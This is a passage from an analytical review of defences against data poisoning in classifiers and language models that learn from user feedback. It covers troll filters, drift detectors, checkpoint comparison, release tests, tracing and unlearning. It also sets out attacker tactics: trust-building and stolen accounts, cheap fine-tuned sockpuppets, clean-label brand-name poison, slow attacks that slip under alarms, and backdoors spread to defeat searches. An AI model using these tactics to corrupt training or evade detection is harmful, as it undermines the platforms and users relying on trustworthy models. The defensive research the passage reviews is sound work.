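The filters start with cross-validation. The software splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and compares the model's predictions for the part left out with the users' labels. Example removal discards every example whose prediction and label disagree. User removal discards everything from a user whose share of disagreements is too high. A combined method discards the worst users and then the remaining examples that look wrong.

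Ju and colleagues also propose a soft score:

score = α f + (1 − α) g

Here f is the trust in this example, meaning the probability that the model gives to the user's label. The average trust in the same user's other examples is g, and α sets the weight of each. With equal weights, a post that scores 0.6 by itself falls to 0.45 if the user's other posts average 0.3:

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45

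If they average 0.9, it rises to 0.75. A threshold of 0.5 would reject the post from the first user and accept the same post from the second.

The table gives the classifier's error rate after training. Perfect removal means that the researchers, who knew which examples came from trolls, took them out themselves.

| Kind of troll | What they contribute | No filter | Example removal | User removal | User and example removal | Soft score | Perfect removal |
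|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only helpers | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Ordinary | Ordinary text, 80% of labels reversed | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Master | Text written to fool a classifier, 80% of labels reversed | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Safe | Everything marked safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Everything marked unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
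| Lazy | Random labels 80% of the time | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Only disguised unsafe text, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, a user's record helped most when combined with a check on each example. Removing users did worse on its own than removing individual examples, probably because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels, and a classifier with only 200 examples can't lose many.

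Even the combined method, which found 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, had a precision of 54%, so nearly half of what it removed was harmless. On a real platform, where far fewer than half of users are trolls, precision would be much lower. The test with no trolls suggests that this might be tolerable, since filtering raised the error rate by at most two points. But Ju and colleagues trained each classifier only once and did not test whether a filter's mistakes would build up over many updates.

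### When filtering makes things worse

No filter in the table worked against gaslight trolls. They post only unsafe text written to get past a classifier, such as an insult with no rude words, and mark it as safe. Training on this material without a filter gave an error rate of 21%, while the methods that consider users raised it to between 28% and 38%.

Ju and colleagues suggest that the trouble comes from combining disguised text with one-sided labels, because the training data contain no correctly labelled examples of such text. The model labels the disguised insult safe, as the troll did, so the troll builds up a good record. Because the model has also learned from many unsafe posts marked safe, its labels may differ from those of helpers who correctly mark something unsafe, and the filter would then discard the examples that the classifier needs. The results for example removal fit this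 account, since it caught only 12% of the gaslight trolls' examples and 71% of what it removed was harmless.

However, user removal had the worst error rate of all, which is puzzling because its reported precision of 100% and recall of 63% should have helped. Ju and colleagues do not explain this. The 24 examples they used to choose each filter's settings also contained the trolls' false labels, so the settings may have been bad.

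Gaslight trolls are a realistic threat because, on any platform that treats unreported posts as harmless, an account whose coded abuse goes unreported contributes the same data as a gaslight troll.

### Real users of BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tested their idea on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged by majority vote whether each message was a good response. The users had not labelled their own messages, so the researchers used an existing safety classifier's scores as the measure of trust. Precision-recall curves showed that, at several settings of the weight, the soft score identified bad messages better than scores for single messages did.

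The result suggests that a user's record is informative, but the test was small. It also measured only how well the methods found bad messages, and no model was trained on the filtered data. Many messages that crowdworkers call bad are off topic or make no sense, and a safety classifier is unlikely to flag those.

A later study, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), did train on filtered feedback. It used 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from BlenderBot 3's users to train a model that predicts whether a reply is good. Discarding the feedback of users who disagreed too often with a cross-validated model raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training instead on 22,928 judgments from paid crowdworkers gave 88.8%, and adding the filtered feedback to those gave 89.2%. Crowdworkers also labelled the test examples, which favours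 a model trained on crowdworkers' labels, but the difference is still large. If a platform can afford some trustworthy labels, they will probably help more than a better filter for its users' votes.

The same study found that users with a bad record in one activity can still be reliable in another. Xu and colleagues classed about 30% of participants as adversarial or toxic based on what they wrote. But when these people liked a reply, crowdworkers also rated it good 81% of the time, compared with 92% for everyone else. Much of the hostile users' feedback therefore seems to have been sincere. A platform that discarded the votes of everyone who swore at its chatbot would lose a lot of usable data, including evidence about how the chatbot behaves when people provoke it.

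Honest feedback is unreliable too. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people failed to notice 91% of the times the researcher secretly swapped their stated preference. A platform therefore can't learn much by asking users to confirm a suspicious vote. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. The signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but the usual accuracy figure hardly changed. General sabotage therefore seems to take a great many votes, though engineers who watch only accuracy might miss it.

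### When hostile users are the majority

Cross-validation compares each user with a model trained on all users. If most of the labels on a subject come from one coordinated group, the model learns that group's labels, and honest users seem to disagree with it too often.

Ilagan (2023) raises this objection to Ju and colleagues' method in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, but doesn't test the two approaches against each other. Ilagan proposes having several users rate the same utterance. Software then sorts the utterances into two groups and estimates how often each user gives each label in each group. This technique, called latent class analysis, uses only the ratings and not the text.

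In Ilagan's simulations, 50 users rated 200 utterances, with five randomly chosen users rating each one. The technique recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels. This is possible because labels from a user who nearly always lies are as informative as those from a truthful user, once the software has identified who is lying. The results were poor when 90% of users gave mostly random labels, because the ratings then contained little information.

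The software can't determine from the ratings alone which of its two groups of posts is safe, because trolls rate posts the opposite way from helpers. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe, which is reasonable for a random sample of posts but could easily be false for posts that users reported or that active learning selected as borderline.

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, assume instead that honest sources outnumber hostile ones, and their method is reliable only if this is true. It learns a trust value for each source of feedback while it learns what good behaviour is. It follows sources with positive values, largely ignores those near zero, and reverses the judgments of those with negative values. All sources count equally at the start, so the majority determines which way the model first moves. When honest sources outnumbered hostile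 ones, the method found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic settings. The larger tests used simulated control tasks, which are very different from social media posts.

A platform could avoid both assumptions by having its staff label a few hundred examples to show which group of users was right. But an attacker who lies about only one subject would still be a problem. In *LLM Hypnosis*, for example, the attacker needed false votes only on the answers he wanted to promote. If the same accounts voted sensibly on everything else, all of these methods would probably treat them as reliable.

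### Models that learn each annotator's view

A platform can train a model to predict how each user would label a text, instead of rejecting suspicious users. An attacker's false labels then mostly train the model to predict that attacker's labels.

Ferdinan and Kocoń (2023), in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI*, tested this on Reddit comments that 82 people had labelled for emotion. In their simulation, malicious annotators gave a negative label to any comment that contained certain common words, such as "government" or "god". An ordinary model would learn that comments about the government are negative. A personalised model also receives the annotator's identity, so it can learn that only certain people give those comments a negative label. The researchers measured how well each model predicted the honest annotators' labels.

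In the first experiment, half the annotators were malicious and every comment contained one of the words. As the chance that a malicious annotator changed a label rose from zero to 50%, the share of the variation in labels that the ordinary model explained (its R²) fell from 24.9% to 13.6%. The personalised model's R² fell only from 28.2% to 26.7%.

The second experiment, in which the researchers varied the share of malicious annotators, was less encouraging. Only half the comments contained the words, and malicious annotators always changed their labels on those comments. Personalised models had no significant advantage until 40% of annotators were malicious, and at 50% only the more elaborate of the two models still had one. Few platforms face attacks on that scale, except perhaps on a narrow subject that honest users rarely discuss.

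Personalisation also needs a record for each person. The first experiment had more than 200 annotations per annotator on average, while many social media users never report anything. A model that predicts each person's reaction is also better suited to personal feeds than to removing posts for everyone, because the platform still has to choose whose views count when it removes a post.

### New, stolen and carefully prepared accounts

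A new account has no record, so the platform has to choose a starting level of trust. If that level is high, an attacker can open a hundred accounts and use each one once. If it is low, the platform will ignore honest newcomers, who may be the first to report a new kind of abuse. In the earlier example, a newcomer's post that scored 0.6 by itself would pass if the platform filled in the missing average with 0.5 and fail if it used 0.3.

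A patient attacker can build a good record before posting poison. Suppose he makes 20 honest posts that each score 0.9, then starts posting poison that scores 0.4. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, a poisoned post passes as long as his other posts average at least 0.6, so 31 poisoned posts can enter the training data before the filter rejects one. If the platform considers only the ten posts before each new one, the filter rejects the eighth poisoned post in a row, but the attacker can then make a few more honest posts and start again.

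A stolen account is even more useful to an attacker because its record is genuine. The platform can look for a sudden change in behaviour, but people also change what they write about when they have a child, fall ill or move abroad. Suspending the account would punish its owner, so it would be fairer to stop training on its new posts until the owner has confirmed their identity. The SafetyMix results provide little evidence about any of these attackers, since each simulated troll behaved the same way throughout.

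### Whether convincing accounts are now cheap

Building a believable record used to take a person's time, but Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) showed in *When Detection Fails* that language models now need little of it. They fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 real tweets and had them write posts on 11 controversial subjects, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. Fine-tuning each model took between ten minutes and three hours and cost between 3 cents and $26.

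The fine-tuned models' posts were very hard to identify. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was right about 94.5% of the time at separating human tweets from those of the standard GPT-4o. For the fine-tuned GPT-4o, this fell to 49.4%, no better than guessing. People did little better, at 53.9%. The most accurate detector for the fine-tuned GPT-4o reached 71.6%, but the researchers had trained it on posts from that same model, and an attacker would keep the model private. The detector was less accurate when they trained it on posts from a closely related fine-tuned model instead.

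A longer record would help only a detector that does better than chance on single posts. If a detector classifies 71.6% of posts correctly and its mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote over 21 posts will be right about 98% of the time. The real benefit probably lies somewhere between that and no improvement, but Dawkins and colleagues did not test whole accounts. A whole account might show signs that nobody could see in a single tweet, such as an opinion repeated too consistently or conflicting details about an invented life.

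The study used models from 2024 and took no special measures to avoid detection, so current attackers could presumably evade it more easily. It covered only short English posts, though, and longer ones may be easier to detect.

Given these results, an attacker can produce convincing text with little effort, including the months of harmless posts that build a good record, but still has to create or buy accounts, keep the platform from connecting them, and persuade real people to respond. Dawkins and colleagues recommend combining the text with details of the account and its network, although planted links can complicate the network evidence. They also warn against treating machine-written text as misconduct in itself, because people use language models to write in a language they don't speak well.

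### Honest users who disagree

These filters pose the greatest risk to honest users who see something others miss. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that sometimes only members of the targeted minority recognise coded abuse. Suppose a woman reports a coded insult, and the classifier gives her label a trust of 0.3 because it doesn't recognise the insult. If her earlier reports, about similar insults, average 0.4, her soft score is 0.35 and the platform ignores her, even though the gaslight troll who wrote the insult may have an excellent record.

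Disagreement like hers usually reflects a difference in judgment rather than carelessness. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive. The annotators had highlighted the words that justified their choice. Those who chose different labels highlighted much the same words, with an average overlap of 0.586, compared with 0.568 for those who chose the same label. Most had apparently read the post carefully but differed on what counts as hateful.

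In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when filters remove annotators whose answers are unusual. They used two datasets in which earlier checks had identified the spammers, people who rush through paid tasks without doing them properly. One contained judgments of harmful language by 123 annotators, 19 of them spammers. The filters worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, about five people. When they removed more, the average labels moved away from those of the honest annotators.

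Most spammers' answers looked like honest people's. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, whereas common filters are designed for spammers who answer at random. Someone who calls everything harmless can often agree with the majority, so a filter based on agreement may keep them and remove a thoughtful dissenter. These spammers wanted easy money and were not trying to change a model, but a coordinated group that was trying to could also repeat one answer.

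Filters also strongly affect the final labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many of the removed answers never reflected a real opinion. That may be true, but whoever sets the limit for inconsistency also decides nearly a fifth of the verdicts.

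Some users fall between trolls and sincere dissenters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that annotators may misreport their preferences to pull a model towards their own beliefs. Someone who dislikes a politician, for example, might report every post that praises him. That user's record would show the pattern but not whether they believed their reports.

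*NUTMEG* (2025) proposes using information about annotators' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. This could protect a minority whose members label alike, but a social network would have to collect sensitive information about its users, and attackers could lie about theirs. A minority community and a coordinated campaign can also produce the same pattern of labels, because the members of each agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. To tell them apart, someone who understands the community's language would have to read a sample of the reports that the filter rejected.

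## Comparing model versions, separating poison from ordinary change, and repairing damage

A platform can also look for attacks by tracking how its data and models change over time. Many systems that learn from a stream already use a drift detector, which raises an alarm when new data differ enough from older data. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) describe more than a dozen drift detectors in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*. Most of these detectors either track the classifier's errors or compare statistics from recent and older examples.

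### Why a drift alarm does not identify an attack

Suppose a toxicity classifier normally disagrees with 5% of the labels, and a detector checks 1,000 labelled posts at a time. The error rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points, so engineers set the alarm three standard deviations above normal, at 7.1%. After a bomb explodes in a city, 40 of the next 1,000 posts describe it, and the classifier wrongly marks 28 of them as threats. With 48 ordinary errors among the other 960 posts, the error rate reaches 7.6% and sets off the alarm.

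Now suppose there was no bomb, and a group of accounts reported 40 of a rival community's harmless posts as abuse. If the platform uses reports as labels and the classifier marks 28 of those posts as harmless, the error rate is again 7.6%. Both cases can also bring unfamiliar words and newly active accounts.

A more careful attack would not set off the alarm. In the earlier example of real insults that mention a football club, both the classifier and the moderators already mark the insults as toxic. Because their labels match, forty such posts would leave the error rate at about 5%, but the next version would learn to associate the club's name with abuse.

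Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors measure how different new data are without examining their content. They describe several ways an attacker can exploit this. The attacker can cause a false alarm so that the model adapts to poison, or add misleading examples during a real change so that it adapts more slowly. Because active learning tends to select unfamiliar posts, the attacker can also waste the labelling budget by making staff spend time on poison, even if they label it correctly.

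The usual response to a detector's warning can make the damage worse. Many systems start saving recent examples, train a new classifier on them, and replace the old one if the change continues. Poisoned posts can make up a much larger share of this smaller training set. Forty of them are 0.004% of a pool of a million examples, but 4% of a buffer of 1,000. It's safer to have people examine the data before the new classifier replaces the old one.

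Korycki and Krawczyk also built a detector meant to withstand poisoning, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct typical examples and checks whether its reconstruction errors follow a new trend. It limits the effect of extreme examples on its own training and ignores features that look corrupted. They compared it with five standard detectors on 12 data streams, including records of network intrusions and particle collisions but no text. When they gave 5% or 10% of examples a random wrong label, all the detectors worked acceptably. At higher rates the standard detectors failed, and in many cases the classifiers that relied on them did little better than guessing. The new detector showed no sharp decline even at 25%.

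Random wrong labels are a weak test, because a real attacker would choose the wrong labels that cause the most damage. The researchers also judged each detector by the accuracy of its classifier, which does not show how many alarms came from real changes and how many from attacks. To separate the two, they assume that real change becomes increasingly common, while attacks come and go and make up a small share of the data. On a social network the reverse could easily happen, since a news story may disappear within three days while a paid campaign may grow for a year.

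More recent work has not solved this problem. In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) poisoned classifiers that learn from the network traffic of household devices and similar equipment. For one decision-tree model, the detector gave 13 alarms with no poison, 13 when they changed the labels of 40% of the training examples, and 10 when they changed all of them. For another model, it gave 0, 15 and 10 alarms in the same three conditions. The study is small and its results are erratic. The decision tree's scores without poison match those of a model that gives every example the most common label, so the alarms for that tree are weak evidence about detectors in general.

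Detectors can also miss real changes. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that some patterns of drift escape commonly used methods. A simple pattern may be enough for an attacker. If a detector only compares each week with the week before, a shift of half a point a week may never set it off, although it adds up to 26 points in a year.

Attackers can also exploit the way people use a drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a malware setting in which analysts inspect the files that look most unusual and add them to the training data. An attacker in that setting wants poisoned files to look unusual enough to be selected, but later malware to look ordinary enough to escape inspection.

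### Drift and false reports in one spam detector

In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured drift and poisoning in a system that learns from user reports. They collected 76,577 spam text messages that people complained about on Twitter and Weibo between 2018 and 2023, and used them to train BERT-based classifiers.

One study measured drift by testing older models on newer spam. A model trained on messages from 2012 caught between 60% and 83% of the spam reported in the first quarter of each year from 2018 to 2023. A model that had also learned from messages up to the end of 2018 caught at least 98% in each of those quarters.

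Age alone cannot explain this difference, because the second model hardly got worse in more than four years. The 2012 collection contained only 747 spam messages, all in English. The later messages were in dozens of languages and came from two websites that also supplied part of the second model's training data. High recall can also be misleading. The researchers' main classifier, trained mostly on spam, caught 99% of spam in a balanced test but wrongly flagged 71% of the harmless messages.

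In the poisoning tests, the assumed attacker had up to hundreds of accounts and posted false complaints. When random harmless tweets made up 1% of the spam reports, overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. In a second attack, the false reports contained a brand name such as "google". At the same 1% share, the classifier flagged up to 54% of harmless messages that contained the name, and overall accuracy fell by 1.58 points.

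Li and colleagues call the second attack stealthy, but an engineer would probably notice that the classifier's errors rose from about 1.1% of messages to 2.7%. The cause would be harder to find, because random false reports reduced overall accuracy almost as much, and a model could also lose that much accuracy as it ages. Only a separate test of messages that mentioned the brand would reveal the targeted attack.

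The attack also worked well when the researchers added the brand name to real spam. This is clean-label poison, so staff who checked the reports would approve them. Li and colleagues suggest keeping a list of brand names and checking reports that contain them. This could protect well-known companies, but the list would probably omit a small charity or a local politician.

The researchers ran the drift and poisoning experiments separately and did not test whether a platform could tell the two apart.

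### Running one example through two versions of a model

Poison that is hard to see in the data may be easier to detect in the model's outputs. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares the outputs of the current model and an older checkpoint on the same example. The method is designed for accumulative poisoning, in which an attacker prepares a model over several batches so that one later batch makes its accuracy collapse.

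They call the difference Memorization Discrepancy:

discrepancy(x) = D( f(x; θ_old), f(x; θ_now) )

Here x is the example, θ_old and θ_now are the two sets of weights, and f gives a model's probability for each label. D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In most of their experiments, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p_old × ln(p_old / p_now) over the labels.

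Suppose an older toxicity classifier gives each of two posts a 90% probability of being harmless and a 10% probability of being toxic. The current version gives 93% and 7% for the first post, and 60% and 40% for the second.

- First post: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.93) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.07) ≈ 0.006
- Second post: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226

The second post scores about 37 times higher, although the older model could not tell them apart.

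Poison made for the current model tends to get a high score because the attacker uses that model's weights to work out which tiny changes to an image will do the most harm. Zhu and colleagues found that the same changes had less effect on the output of an older checkpoint, which has different weights. The two versions therefore disagree more about the poisoned image than about the original.

The method depends on choosing a checkpoint that is old enough. For the image classifier ResNet-18, going back four passes through the training data gave an average discrepancy of 0.73 for poisoned images and 0.43 for clean ones. Going back 28 passes gave 4.02 and 0.73. For another classifier, VGG-11, poisoned images scored lower than clean ones at five of the six intervals up to 24 passes, and scored clearly higher only from 28 passes onwards. A platform that keeps only its last few checkpoints might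 have none old enough. These scores are also averages, whereas a filter has to judge single examples.

Zhu and colleagues also compared poison with natural distribution shift, using photographs of house numbers, which differ obviously from the animals and vehicles in the main dataset. The discrepancy rose more for poisoned images than for house numbers as they went back to older checkpoints.

That is encouraging, but house numbers don't represent a new trend on a social network well. Suppose the current toxicity classifier has learned a new slur since the older checkpoint. The two versions will disagree strongly about honest posts that contain it, because the update worked. A filter based on their disagreement might discard the examples the platform most needs.

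The researchers' full defence keeps images with a high discrepancy but adjusts their pixels slightly to undo the suspected manipulation, stopping when the discrepancy falls below a threshold. The table shows accuracy after training on clean data and after a full attack. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs, and SVHN is the collection of house numbers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-100, attacked |
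|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 50.4% | 70.4% | 32.6% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 75.1% | 88.3% | 43.8% |
| Adjusting every image | 77.2% | 75.3% | 88.7% | 44.4% |
| Adjusting images with a high discrepancy | 84.7% | 77.3% | 88.8% | 45.4% |

Adjusting every image harmed clean training, and using the older model to choose which images to adjust avoided most of that harm. But under attack, the full method beat gradient clipping, a much simpler precaution that caps the size of each update, by only 0.5 to 2.2 points, so the older model added little protection beyond what clipping gave. Clipping also gave higher accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

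Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the measure and limits the discrepancy of his poison. As they tightened the limit, the final drop in accuracy shrank from 30 points to about 5. An attacker using this kind of poison apparently has to give up most of its effect to stay hidden.

Other attackers do not calculate anything from the current weights, such as accounts that post insults about a football club or people who vote for false claims about invented animals. Because their poison was not fitted to the current model, it may escape this test, and they may not have to give anything up to evade it. All the experiments used images. Posts cannot be adjusted a pixel at a time, so a platform would have to drop suspicious ones or send them to staff.

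### Testing an update before release

A platform that continually fine-tunes its model can train a candidate and compare it with the last trusted version before releasing it. This comparison needs a protected test set of posts that staff have chosen and labelled and that neither model has trained on. Users must have no influence over the labels.

Suppose the test set has 10,000 posts, 50 of them about the topic that an attacker has targeted.

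| Posts | Number | Last trusted version correct | Candidate correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted topic | 50 | 45 (90%) | 35 (70%) |
| Everything else | 9,950 | 9,455 (95.0%) | 9,455 (95.0%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,500 (95.0%) | 9,490 (94.9%) |

Accuracy on the topic has fallen by 20 points, but overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.1 points. Testing on a different 10,000 posts would typically change the overall figure by about 0.2 points, so nobody would delay a release over a 0.1-point drop.

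The result for the topic alone is much harder to explain by chance. If ten answers changed and each was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance that all ten would get worse is 1 in 1,024. But a platform that tests 100 topics, with ten changed answers in each, has about a 9% chance of at least one such result by luck, so staff should read the posts before they blame anyone.

If the test set had no posts on the topic, the candidate would match the trusted version exactly and pass. The test does not need many such posts. Twenty harmless messages that mentioned the brand would probably have been enough to reveal Li and colleagues' brand-name attack. The poisoned classifier would have flagged about 11 of them, whereas the original wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless messages, or one or two in 20. However, it is hard to know which name to include.

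A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase is harder to find because nobody has a reason to test that phrase. Engineers could search the new training data for words that have suddenly become common under one label, insert them into harmless test posts, and see whether the classification changes. This might catch a single planted word but would probably miss an ordinary combination of words or an emotional writing style used as a trigger.

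The test set also goes out of date. If staff labelled posts containing "gammon" before it became an insult, a candidate model that has correctly learned the new meaning will seem to have got worse. Staff have to revise old labels and add new subjects. They should not rely only on user reports to find those subjects, because an attacker can influence the reports.

They can also look at where the two versions disagree on live traffic. If the versions disagree on 1% of a million daily posts, that is 10,000 disagreements a day. If an attack caused 100 of them, a random sample of 300 would contain about three. Grouping the disagreements by subject or by unusual words would make the 100 much easier to find.

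A platform that compares each version only with the previous one can miss a slow attack. If it accepts drops of up to three points on any topic, an attacker who causes a two-point drop every month passes every test and causes a 20-point drop in ten months. A second comparison with a fixed older version would reveal the total drop. Kloft and Laskov analysed the same problem in filters that adapt to new data.

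Platforms can also test smaller groups of examples, an approach called reject on negative impact. Engineers train one model with a batch and another without it, and drop the batch if it makes the model worse on the trusted test set. A thousand batches would need about a thousand extra training runs, so this is practical only with small models. Estimating a batch's effect from the gradients in the earlier formula for the accumulative attack takes less computation. If v·g is negative for a batch, learning from it should make the model worse on the trusted examples. In principle, this check could stop the last batch of such an attack just before the collapse, although the model would remain vulnerable to the next one.

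An attacker can also spread poisoned posts across many batches. If 500 poisoned posts are divided evenly among 100 batches, each batch contains only five and may have no measurable effect. Testing by batch is also no better than testing the whole update if the trusted test set does not include the targeted topic.

Thota and Nilizadeh propose a test for summarisation models whose training data the defender does not have. They make small changes to the first three sentences of a document, such as swapping letters or replacing a word with a synonym, and record how often the model leaves those sentences out of its summary. The score is

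(omission rate after the changes − omission rate before) / omission rate before

If omissions rise from 10% to 40%, the score is 3. Clean models averaged 3.0, and poisoned ones averaged between 8.2 and 10.9, depending on how much of their data the researchers had poisoned. A threshold of 7.5 separated them completely. The researchers think poisoning makes summarisers rely more than usual on the start of a document. A classifier that judges single posts may not have this weakness, so the score may not work for it.

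### Tracing a failure to its training data

Once a model has failed in public, engineers know at least one post that it gets wrong, which makes the poisoned training examples much easier to find. They can calculate each training example's influence on the model's output for that post, instead of averaging influence scores over a large test set, and then check whether the most influential examples share accounts, dates or wording.

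Honest posts will also rank highly, because a model learns about any subject from related posts. Engineers can test a suspicion by retraining without the suspected posts and checking whether the failure disappears. They should also retrain without a random group of posts of the same size, in case the failure is so unstable that any small change would make it disappear. Even if the suspected posts are confirmed as the cause, the account owners may not be responsible, because their accounts may have been stolen.

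When engineers don't suspect any particular data, they might try a binary search. If one of 64 weekly batches contains all the poison, they could remove half the batches, retrain, and check whether the damage disappears. This would show which half contains the poison, and repeating the process on that half would find the batch in six rounds.

This search can fail if the poison is spread out. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor and 100 were not. If an attacker spread 600 evenly through the data, removing either half would leave 300, so the backdoor would survive both times and each half would seem harmless. Training a clean checkpoint on each half separately would work better. The backdoor would appear both times, so the engineers would know that both halves contained poison.

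Tracing starts only after someone notices a failure. If an attacker uses a backdoor only twice a year, for a few posts each time, the platform may never notice a failure to trace.

### Rollback, retraining and unlearning

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint is the quickest repair, but it works only if that checkpoint predates the poison. If an attack began in March and engineers noticed it in June, the April and May checkpoints have also learned from the poison. Engineers need to find out when the poison first arrived, then restore the February checkpoint and lose what the model has learned from honest posts since then.

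They can recover most of that by starting from the February checkpoint and repeating the later updates without the poisoned posts. If they instead keep training the June model on clean data, the attack may weaken only slowly, as Souly and colleagues found with some backdoors.

They must also look for indirect effects. Between March and June, the poisoned model may have selected posts for labelling, or removed posts that the platform then used as examples of abuse. Deleting the attacker's posts does not correct labels that came from the model's mistakes, and other models may have trained on those labels too.

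Unlearning changes the existing model's weights to reduce the effect of chosen examples, without repeating the training. Thota and Nilizadeh used gradient ascent, which reverses the usual update:

θ′ = θ + α ∇ℓ(poisoned examples)

Adding the gradient instead of subtracting it makes the model fit the poisoned examples worse. Too many steps would damage the rest of the model, so the researchers allowed at most 50. Every ten steps, they checked summary quality on 500 clean documents and restored the previous checkpoint if quality fell below 95% of its original level.

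The table compares several ways to repair a model after 10% of its training data was poisoned. Recovery is the researchers' measure of how much of the poisoned behaviour disappeared on new documents. The times are averages over nine models and six datasets.

| Repair | Recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the poison and retraining | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Gradient-ascent unlearning | 85.3% | 14 minutes |
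| Retraining only the affected parts of a model trained in ten parts | 76.1% | 22 minutes |
| Removing the neurons most active on poison | 70.0% | 8 minutes |

Unlearning saved four minutes compared with retraining but left about 15% of the bad behaviour in place, so retraining is the better choice for a small classifier. For large language models, a round of unlearning took about 8 minutes, while retraining took several hours. A company with a large chatbot might reasonably use unlearning as a temporary repair while it retrains.

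The 85.3% estimate may also be unreliable, because the researchers used the same kinds of classifiers to find the poison and to check whether it was gone. Any poison these classifiers miss can survive the repair and go uncounted.

The results under adaptive attacks are hard to interpret too. When the attacker mixed high-, medium- and low-influence poison, detection recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The detailed results report 89.2% recovery for this attack, but the summary puts recovery under adaptive attacks at 78% to 82%. The higher figure would mean that unlearning also removes much of the effect of poison that the detector missed.

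Retraining has a similar weakness, since it excludes only the poison that someone has found. If a platform has found only some of it, using those examples to teach the model the right answer may work better than deleting them. An approach like this helped the graph defence RIGBD when its detection was weak, and Souly and colleagues got good results by training a poisoned model on examples of the correct behaviour.

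Backdoors make it especially hard to know whether a repair has worked. Thota and Nilizadeh's poison had no trigger and changed how the model summarised ordinary documents, so they could see the bad behaviour disappear. A model with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary documents both before and after unlearning, so engineers who don't know the trigger can't check whether the backdoor is gone. Their safest option is to go back to a checkpoint from before the attack, if they know when it began.

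After any repair, staff should update the protected test set with posts like the one the model failed on. Otherwise the same attack could pass the next release test.

### What a platform must keep

None of these repairs works without records, and the platform has to start keeping them before an attack.

| Record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Every training example as the model received it, with its label, date and account | Finding poison and retraining without it |
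| Where each label came from, such as staff, user reports or an earlier model | Finding labels that an attacker or a poisoned model influenced |
| Which examples went into each version, in what order and with what settings | Repeating later updates from an old checkpoint |
| Checkpoints, including some from many months ago | Rollback and comparing versions |
| Each version's test results by topic | Working out when a failure began |

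The platform needs to store a copy of each post as it was when the model trained on it, because users can edit their posts afterward and an attacker can delete all of theirs. For graph models, the platform also needs a copy of the links as they were on the day of training, since people can unfollow each other.

Storing old checkpoints and posts is usually affordable. A model with 400 million parameters takes about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so two years of monthly checkpoints would fill less than 40 gigabytes. Saving an online learner of that size every hour would take about 14 terabytes a year, which is still manageable for a large company. Storing a million posts a day at one kilobyte each would add 365 gigabytes a year.

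Privacy is a bigger obstacle, because people who delete a post expect the platform to delete it too, and the law may require it. The platform could keep a short digital fingerprint of each deleted post, which would show whether a known post was in the training data but couldn't be read or used for training. A restricted copy that expires after a fixed time would be more useful, as long as it lasts longer than attacks usually take to discover. If copies expire after 90 days and engineers discover an attack after 120, they can still roll back the model but can no longer examine the deleted posts from the attack's first month.
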